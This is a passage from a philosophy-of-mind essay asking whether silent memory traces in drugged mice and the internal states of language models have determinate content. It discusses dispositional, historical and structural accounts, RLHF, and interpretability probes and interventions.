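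However, a silent trace may not survive every treatment. In *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026) shone light on fibres running from marked neurons in the hippocampus to the amygdala, a region involved in fear. The light made 9 undrugged mice and 8 mice given anisomycin freeze more. It had no significant effect on 7 mice given both anisomycin and a second drug that blocks protein production in another way. The groups were small, and the researchers tested only one pathway. They think it plausible that anisomycin alone lets new connections between the marked cells form but stops them growing, while the two drugs together prevent both, but they didn't test this directly.

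Another result challenges the idea that strengthening serves only to give cues access. In *Synaptic potentiation of engram cells is necessary and sufficient*, Cardozo, de Sousa and colleagues (2025) reversed the strengthening of connections onto marked neurons in the amygdala. This impaired the mice's fear memory, which was still impaired four weeks after training. They also created a fear the mice had never learned. On separate days, they marked the neurons active in a box and those active during shocks elsewhere, then stimulated both sets with rapid pulses of light. The mice afterwards froze in that box but not in another. If strengthening alone can link a place to a shock, it may be part of what the brain stores.

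### Does a silent memory keep its content?

Before researchers switched on the laser, the trace in a drugged mouse explained almost nothing the mouse did. The argument from idleness therefore implies that we had no ground then for calling it a memory of chamber B. But the laser light, like the magnetic pulse in the working-memory experiments, carried no information about what it revived, so the difference between the mice that froze and the unshocked mice that didn't must already have been in their brains. It would be strange if the trace came to be about chamber B only when the laser came on. The objection that the mice's connections, not their content, explain the freezing applies equally to undrugged mice.

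The experiments don't show exactly what the trace's content is. Freezing is a crude response, and light might produce fear without any thought of a particular place. The experiment in which mice came to fear chamber A counts against this, because the trace affected which chamber they feared. Even so, the trace might be about the chamber, its smell or a kind of place.

A historical account can handle this case easily, because Chamber B produced the trace and later events can't change that. The trace would keep its content as long as it existed, though after treatment with two drugs it may be unclear whether it still exists. The artificial fear that Cardozo and colleagues created is a harder case, since no shock in the box had produced it. But the mice had been in the box and had felt shocks, so each half of the false memory came from experience in the ordinary way.

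Dretske's account probably gives the same answer. Training connected the trace to freezing because of what it indicated, and the light shows that the connection survived. If this was enough to give the trace a function, the trace keeps that function while ordinary cues can't reach it. On Ramsey's account, the trace does not do the job of representing while it is silent, but it could still count as a representation if a possible job is enough. The trace would need less repair to do its job than M would after the stroke, because its outgoing connections still work.

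A dispositional account has the most trouble. Chamber B would now seldom activate the trace. Light would, but nobody thinks the memory is about light. On the dispositional account, then, the memory seems to lose its content when the drug takes effect. It might also regain that content without the animal learning anything new about the chamber. *Rescue of long-term memory after reconsolidation blockade* describes fear memories that anisomycin had suppressed after recall and that returned when the researchers gave the animals a reminder shock. On this account, the shock would restore both the animal's access to the memory and what the memory was about.

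The theorist could say that the drug only masks the disposition, which is more plausible if the route from the chamber to the trace still exists and something else blocks it. *Feedforward inhibition lets protein synthesis inhibitors block natural but spare optogenetic recall* presents a computer model in which the block is feedforward inhibition, where an incoming signal also excites cells that suppress its target. But the drug also left the connections leading into the trace weak, so the route was partly missing, not just blocked. Some disposition did remain. When the MIT team returned drugged mice to chamber B, marked neurons in two connected regions became active less often than in undrugged mice but still more often than chance. The theorist could base the content on this remaining disposition, but then she would have to say how weak a disposition can be before the content disappears.

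M after the stroke is the reverse case. Snakes would activate it, but nothing would follow, so a dispositional account gives it content more easily than an account based on use. If the stroke had also cut the connections into M, neither snakes nor a surgeon's electrode would affect Roberta through M. Nothing M would do could then give it content, though its history might, if snakes had once killed her ancestors' neighbours.

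## Whether artificial systems have determinate content

In 1980, ten years before he published the connection principle, Searle argued that running a program can't by itself give a machine thoughts. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside push in slips of paper written in Chinese, and the man looks up the shapes in the rulebook to find which characters to write in reply. His replies are so good that they take him for a Chinese speaker, but he has no idea what any of the characters mean. A computer running the same program would do only what he does, so Searle concluded that it wouldn't understand them either.

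Some critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that the world would affect its symbols. Searle answered by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the slips now come from the camera and some of his replies move the arms, but nobody has told him this, and he still doesn't know what the characters mean.

Fodor agreed, in a comment published with Searle's paper, that running a program isn't enough for content. But he thought the example of the man in the robot showed only that one kind of causal link was wrong. The right kind might give the robot's symbols content, as it presumably does for states of our brains. Searle replied that no other link would help. However egg foo yung caused a symbol to appear, the man couldn't take the symbol to mean egg foo yung unless he was aware of the link, which already requires states with content.

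Searle's reply requires more than content seems to need. Roberta doesn't know that M exists, let alone what would activate it, and the man is only one part of the robot. But Fodor hadn't yet said what the right kind of link was. He later tried to explain it as asymmetric dependence, and the problems with that account also arise when we ask what a machine's states are about.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a machine's internal states can be about things in the world independently of how people interpret them, which is also the question about M. They leave aside whether the machine understands anything.

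### What activates a language model's states

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how text continues. A program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The network's layers change these vectors based on the surrounding tokens, and the last layer assigns a probability to every possible next token.

Suppose a model trained only on text has a state, S, that becomes active when it processes the sentence "A snake crossed the path". S might be a direction in the model's activation space, so that S is more active the further an activation vector extends in that direction. A snake can't activate S unless someone writes about it.

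In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared a language model to a superintelligent octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers one speaker in place of the other. It cannot connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts, so its messages seem to mean something only because a person reads them. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. But the argument does not depend on this prediction, since a good answer might still come from patterns in the signals.

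A dispositional account seems to support Bender and Koller, because the distance problem arises again. Snakes can activate S only through words that someone has written, so by Fodor's test S is about text, just as M was about the pattern on Roberta's retina.

A defender could answer, as Fodor did about COW, that S can be activated in many ways. Perhaps "serpent" and "something legless hissed at her from under the log" also activate it, but "the plumber pushed a snake down the drain" does not. If so, S isn't about the word "snake", because the texts that activate it are alike in being about snakes.

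Texts about snakes share a pattern of word use as well as a subject, since writers tend to mention snakes near words like "venom" and "coiled". To test which of these a model's internal state S responds to, we could use a story in which something lies coiled and hissing in the grass and turns out to be a leaking hose. If S becomes inactive when the story mentions the tap, it seems to respond to the subject and not the vocabulary. But "tap" is another word, so a more complicated pattern of word use could also explain this result. For a text-only model, every difference in subject that could affect S is also a difference in text.

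Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, mentions another obstacle. People often write about things that are absent, long gone or imaginary, so the word "snake" on a page is poor evidence that a snake was near the writer. This needn't rule out determinate content, because questions and stray thoughts also activate a person's concept of a cow when no cow is there. In a person, though, cows themselves sometimes activate the concept through the senses. Fodor could treat that connection as the basic one, but a text-only model lacks it.

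### Images and tools

Some models also take images. In one method of training, the model learns to predict whether an image and a caption belong together. As a result, a picture of a snake and a sentence about a snake get similar vectors. If S belongs to a model like this and someone connects a camera, a snake in front of the camera would activate S. The pixels correspond to the pattern on Roberta's retina. Snakes are then at least a candidate for S's content on the dispositional account, although its defenders still have to explain why S isn't about the pixels.

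Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that images are what matters. They find that researchers use "grounding" for five different relations. A representation may have a connection with:

- the thing it refers to
- sensory representations in the same system
- other words
- what the other person in a conversation means
- facts in a database

Only the connection with the thing itself explains how a representation comes to be about the world. Connecting the vector for a sentence about snakes to the vector for a picture of one doesn't explain what makes the picture's vector about snakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore conclude that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for a representation to be about the world. They are right that connecting two vectors isn't enough, but a dispositional theorist is interested in the connection between the snake and the camera, and a text-only model has no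 equivalent.

When a model acts through tools, its success can also depend on objects in the world, not just on whether its next sentence is a likely one. Williams gives the example of SayCan, a 2022 system that used a language model to control a robot. If someone said they had spilled a drink, the robot could find a sponge, find the spill and wipe it up. If a state that normally responds to sponges became active in front of a loaf of bread, the robot would pick up the bread and fail to clean up the drink. A model that uses a web browser is an intermediate case because it acts mostly on text and images.

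### Borrowing reference from other people

Perhaps a text-only model doesn't need its own connection with snakes, because the people who wrote its training text had one. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued along these lines in 2024. In their example, Luke, who has never heard of Peano, reads a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, because Gödel proved the result. Luke can refer to Peano because other people's uses of the name connect him to Peano, much as Putnam could refer to elms without being able to recognise one. The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history, so Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the model's words may refer to things too.

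Ostertag (2025) replies in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history doesn't explain its reference. People on Earth have encountered H2O but never XYZ, which can explain why "water" refers to H2O and not XYZ. But every encounter with water was also an encounter with oxygen, so the word's history can't explain why it refers to H2O and not oxygen.

Chemists know the difference, but they too say "water" when they want a drink from the tap. Even at work, they apply the word more strictly in a study of isotopes than when they ask for a warm water bath. For deference to chemists to settle what ordinary speakers mean, speakers would have to defer to exactly the right uses, and Ostertag doubts that history alone could determine which uses those are.

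This is the same problem of overlap we saw with snakes and vertebrates, and it affects human speakers as much as machines. Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that they don't have to solve it, because whatever made "water" refer to H2O, Luke and the model could both borrow the word with its reference.

Ostertag cites Kripke's view that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If a man hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he isn't using it to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very undemanding, since most speakers couldn't describe it. They leave open whether a language model could have one.

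A model's dispositions might give us some reason to count its use of "Napoleon" as a continuation of ours. The model is usually disposed to say that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, while someone who has named an aardvark Napoleon is disposed to say that Napoleon eats ants. However, this wouldn't show that the model has borrowed the reference if continuing a practice requires wanting to take part in it.

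Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021 dropping the requirement of an intention, because it comes from theories of human speakers. On their view, a system can refer to the dominant source of a set of information it received in training. If most of what it received under the name "Peano" ultimately came from Peano, it can refer to him, even if much of the information is false.

Both proposals are historical, so they don't require that a snake could activate anything in the model. They are also mainly about words, so to apply them to S, we need a reason to think that S is the state that underlies the model's use of "snake", as Luke's concept of Peano underlies his use of the name.

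### Are a model's words meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if their producer has the right intentions, and that language models don't have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman called Sita, who sees something in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to mean that. Most people would still say that her statement is false, so her intention seems to determine what "bat" means here, even though her listeners have good reason to interpret it differently. If a model produces the same sentence without any intention, nothing determines which kind of bat it is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the model's sentence to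 a trail that an ant happens to leave in the sand. A passer-by may read the trail as a sentence about bats, but only by pretending that someone wrote it.

They don't require conscious intentions. Sita's intention may consist in the fact that her thought about the animal explains her choice of words. But they give several reasons for doubting that a model has even this much:

- Tokens often don't correspond to units of meaning.
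- The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so nothing in it marks its vectors as language.
- Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens.
- The token for "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport.

The claim about "bat" is true only at the start of the process. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that these networks build representations that depend on context, so in later layers "bat" can have one vector in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about cricket. When a model writes "bat", it could therefore be in either of two states, as Sita could.

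The argument from training is also too quick. Natural selection favoured Roberta's ancestors for surviving and reproducing, and may have produced M because responding to snakes helped them do so. Training a network to predict text might similarly produce states about snakes if those states help it predict text about snakes, though whether it does is an empirical question.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has English syntax but completely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights as a model trained on ours. They take this to show that a model's outputs depend on statistics and not on meaning. But an externalist should expect the two models to have different contents despite having the same weights, just as the two Oscars have different thoughts despite having the same brain states.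 The example is a problem for the view that the weights alone fix a model's content. It is also a problem for a purely dispositional account, since the same texts would activate the same states in both models.

### What training rewards

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to explain the content of a model's states by the functions those states acquire during training. Williams develops a similar idea by comparing two stages of training.

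In the first stage, usually called pre-training, the network predicts the next token of an existing text. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that token was "Warsaw", the error is about 0.22 if the network gave it a probability of 0.8, and about 2.3 if it gave it only 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

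Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard the news. A pre-trained model still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, because most people would still write "Warsaw". Williams concludes that its task is to predict text, because pre-training rewarded it for matching the text.

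Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

1. People compare pairs of the model's answers and say which they prefer, for example because it is more helpful or honest.
2. A second network learns to predict their preferences.
3. Training adjusts the model so that its answers get higher scores from the second network.

During RLHF, a false answer can lose to another answer because it is false. Williams therefore thinks that the model can acquire the task of giving true answers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that some models could refer to things in limited domains without RLHF. It asks what such reference achieves if it isn't evidence that the model understands language. One answer is that reference would make the model's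 states correct or incorrect. Roberta's M also needs to be correct or incorrect if she is to mistake a hose for a snake.

The difficulty with RLHF is that people reward answers they believe to be true. If they all think a harmless snake is venomous, the model gets a higher score for saying so. We could then describe its task as saying what the raters believe, and its states might be about the raters' opinions, not snakes. Williams could reply that raters' opinions about snakes are often right because of what snakes are like. This is plausible when the raters check the facts, but less so when they go by what sounds right. A robot rewarded only when the floor was dry would avoid this problem, because its reward would not depend on anyone's opinion.

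Even if RLHF gives the whole model the task of telling the truth about snakes, it doesn't follow that S is about snakes. S may have formed during pre-training, and the model may give correct answers without using it. We have to look inside the model to find out what S contributes.

### Structures that match the world

S might instead get its content from similarity of structure, as the parts of a map do. A set of internal states corresponds structurally to a set of things if we can pair them up so that relations among the states match relations among the things. The relations can be of different kinds. In some language models, for example, vectors for similar colours lie closer together than vectors for very different colours. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found modest but statistically significant matches of this kind in models trained only on text.

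Structural correspondence is an attractive basis for content in a text-only model, because it doesn't require that colours or snakes activate anything. But such correspondences are easy to find. Williams points out that distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and the frog's states still wouldn't be about asteroids. Even a match that is no coincidence may be a side effect of learning patterns of word use. People write about turquoise and navy in ways that reflect how the colours look, so a model that matches those patterns will also match the colours to some extent.

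Some researchers have argued that different models develop similar internal structures as they grow because they are approaching the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similarity between models doesn't show what either model represents. They also cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations grows with the size of the model, so coincidental matches may be more likely in larger models. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some of the more local ones remained.

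Williams therefore adds two conditions. The model's later processing must respond to the relations among the internal states, and the match with the world must help explain why the model succeeds at its task. He illustrates the first condition with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. If neurons differed slightly in colour, and these differences happened to match something in the environment, the colours still wouldn't represent anything, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

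### Probes and interventions

Researchers use probes to find out what information they can read from a model's states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activity of each unit by a number and adds up the results. If the units have activities a₁ to aₙ, a probe for latitude has the form:

estimated latitude = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The researchers choose the numbers b and w₁ to wₙ by training the probe on places whose latitude they know. They then test it on other places.

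In a study first released in 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave two families of language models, Llama-2 and Pythia, the names of places and events, and trained probes to recover locations and dates from the activity in certain layers. The probes worked fairly well, even for examples outside the training data. Activity along some directions also tended to follow the order of events in time.

This shows that someone with a probe can read locations from the model's activity, but not that the model uses them. Someone with the right instruments could also read information from the colours of Shea's neurons.

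Researchers test whether a network uses an internal state by changing that state and seeing what happens to the output. In a 2024 experiment that Williams describes, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gave models the capital of France as an example, then asked for the capital of Poland. At one layer, the network added a vector to its current state. The state favoured the output "Poland" before the addition and "Warsaw" after it. When the researchers extracted the vector and added it while the model was processing other countries, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The intervention often improved the correct city's ranking without making it the model's answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

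So later processing seems to respond to at least one relation between vectors. But the relation might be between countries and their capitals, or only between two groups of words that often occur together. In 2023, Chen and colleagues came closer to testing whether the vectors match the world. They used a probe to find directions in two models that seemed to stand for latitude and longitude. A model became much worse at identifying a city's country when they pushed its internal state for the city away from the true location, and slightly better when they pushed it towards the true location.

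Williams thinks the researchers should have measured how likely the answers were as text, not whether they were true, because both models had only been pre-trained. He also notes that they didn't compare how well the models' states matched geography with how well they matched patterns of word use. He suggests making this comparison in cases where the two differ. For instance, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". One could adjust a model's states to match either the actual capitals or the more common pairings, then see which change improves its performance more. If a pre-trained model predicted text better when its states matched the actual capitals more closely, this would be good evidence that it relied on a correspondence with the world.

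Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that a state of a language model represents a property only if it meets three criteria:

- Information: a probe can recover the property from the state.
- Use: the model uses this information, so that interfering with it makes the model perform worse.
- Misrepresentation: the state can be wrong, carrying the information that the property is present when it isn't.

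The criteria work together. S might meet the information criterion if a probe could distinguish texts about snakes from other texts. It would meet the use criterion if removing this information made the model worse at answering questions about snakes. It would meet the misrepresentation criterion if the story about the hose activated S and the model then continued as if the story were about a snake.

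An intervention can remove more than the researchers intend. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports Harding's criticism of a popular method that repeatedly removes whatever a linear probe could use to detect a property. If texts about snakes are usually also about danger, the method may remove information about both, so the result won't show which of them the model was using.

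Similarly, in 2023 several researchers trained probes to classify sentences as true or false from a model's activity, and one group described this as extracting the model's belief. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that the probes didn't work reliably on new kinds of sentences and that a state isn't a belief unless the system uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new sets of sentences and tested whether changing the model's internal states changed its outputs. Williams and colleagues cite this as a case where a philosophical objection led to better experiments.

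Some philosophers would ask for more than Harding does. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, says that for the kind of representation theories of mind try to explain, an error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only for an observer who compares the state with the world. Harding lets the researcher choose the task that defines success, whereas Williams looks for it in the model's training history. His approach brings history back into the account, but it means that error doesn't depend only on what the researcher hoped for.

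None of these tests addresses every kind of indeterminacy. A probe for snakes is also a probe for undetached snake parts, and no intervention on a model could change one without changing the other. This problem is no worse for S than for Roberta's M. The tests are most useful for deciding between snakes and the word "snake", or between capitals and large cities, because one can occur without the other.

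### Features that the input doesn't activate

S is probably inactive when someone asks a model about income tax. Researchers call states like S "features", though Williams and colleagues warn that the word sometimes means a vehicle, such as a direction in the space of activity, and sometimes the vehicle's content. The vehicle's inactivity during the tax question doesn't imply that it has no content.

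In the ordinary case, S is dormant. Sentences about snakes activated it during training and would activate it again. Its content can be explained by the past activations on a historical theory, or by the possible ones on a dispositional theory. On both theories, if S has any content when it is active, it can keep that content while inactive, such as during a conversation about tax.

A feature that no input has ever activated is more like M. Suppose the training data never mentions Oxley, an invented town, but a description of its location would put the model in a state between its states for two neighbouring towns. That state has no history, but on a structural account it might already have a content, because its place among the other states would match Oxley's place among the other towns. In much the same way, Saul's concept of addition supports sums he has never done. The Oxley state could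 have a content in this way only because the model already uses the surrounding states for other towns. An isolated feature that nothing had activated would have no such support.

Other features are inert, either because no ordinary text activates them or because they affect nothing later in the network when it does. Researchers can still activate the first kind by changing the model's activity directly, as the laser did in the drugged mice. A probe might still read information from the second kind, but those features would fail Harding's use criterion and Williams's first condition.

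Artificially activating a feature shows what the feature can do, but it is less clear what this shows about the feature's content. In 2025 Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether language models could detect states that he had inserted into them. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2026 that his results show only that a model can detect interference with its states, not that it has direct access to what the inserted state is about. Even if a model reported that it was "thinking" about snakes, we would need to know what its word "snakes" referred to before we could use the report to settle what the state was about.

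It is also unclear which inactive features exist. Many features don't correspond to single units, so researchers often look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes a model's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. The number and detail of the features depend on the researchers' settings. With one setting they might find a single feature for snakes, and with another, separate features for pet snakes and venomous ones. A text about vipers would activate the general feature under the first setting, but would leave the feature for pet snakes inactive under the second.

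Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct set of features, as some researchers hope, because biologists usefully describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules. If Williams and colleagues are right, the feature for snakes and the feature for pet snakes may both be real. But then Lane's worry about what counts as an activation of M also applies here. If the feature for pet snakes appears in only one description and nothing is activating it, a dispositional theorist needs some other reason to count it as part of the model, such as the effects it would have on later processing.

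### Copies without a training history

A company that trains a model usually runs many copies of it. Each copy has the original's finished weights but was never trained itself. If content depended on each copy's own training, most of the models people use would have no content, even though the original did.

A historical theorist needn't accept this, because an ordinary copy, unlike Swampman, has a relevant history. It has its weights because the original had them, and the original had them because of what training rewarded. In the same way, Roberta could inherit a function for M from ancestors who met snakes.

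A closer match would be a model whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to be identical to those of a trained model. Given the same text, with any random choices fixed in the same way, it would produce the same answers. The theories treat it differently:

- On a purely dispositional account, its states have whatever content the trained model's states have.
- On Cappelen and Dever's proposal, it refers to nothing, because there was no training stage in which it could receive information.
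- On Williams's account, its states match the world as well as the trained model's do, but no training has given it a task at which this match could help it succeed.
- On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the words of both models are meaningless.

On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, the accidental model seems to refer to nobody when it first produces the name "Peano", because it has never been in contact with other people's words. But if a user asks it about Peano, the name in the question has the usual history connecting it to Peano. The model could then use the name to refer to him in its answer, if borrowing a name is as easy as it was for Luke. Two identical sentences from the same model would then differ in meaning depending on whether the model or the user mentioned the name first.

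The accidental model might also acquire content gradually. Landau and Keren explain that Shea thinks a new duplicate has no settled content at first but can acquire it by interacting with its surroundings and learning from the results. This may not help if the model's weights stay fixed during use, since it then doesn't learn in the way Shea describes. But Shea also allows a state to acquire a function by helping the system persist. If people keep the accidental model running because its answers about snakes are good, S could acquire a function without any change in the weights.

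The accidental model's states would acquire functions only over time, and only if they affected its answers. If nobody asked it about snakes, S would stay inactive and acquire no function. In an ordinary copy of the trained model, S could stay inactive for just as long and still be about snakes, because training had already put S to use in the original.
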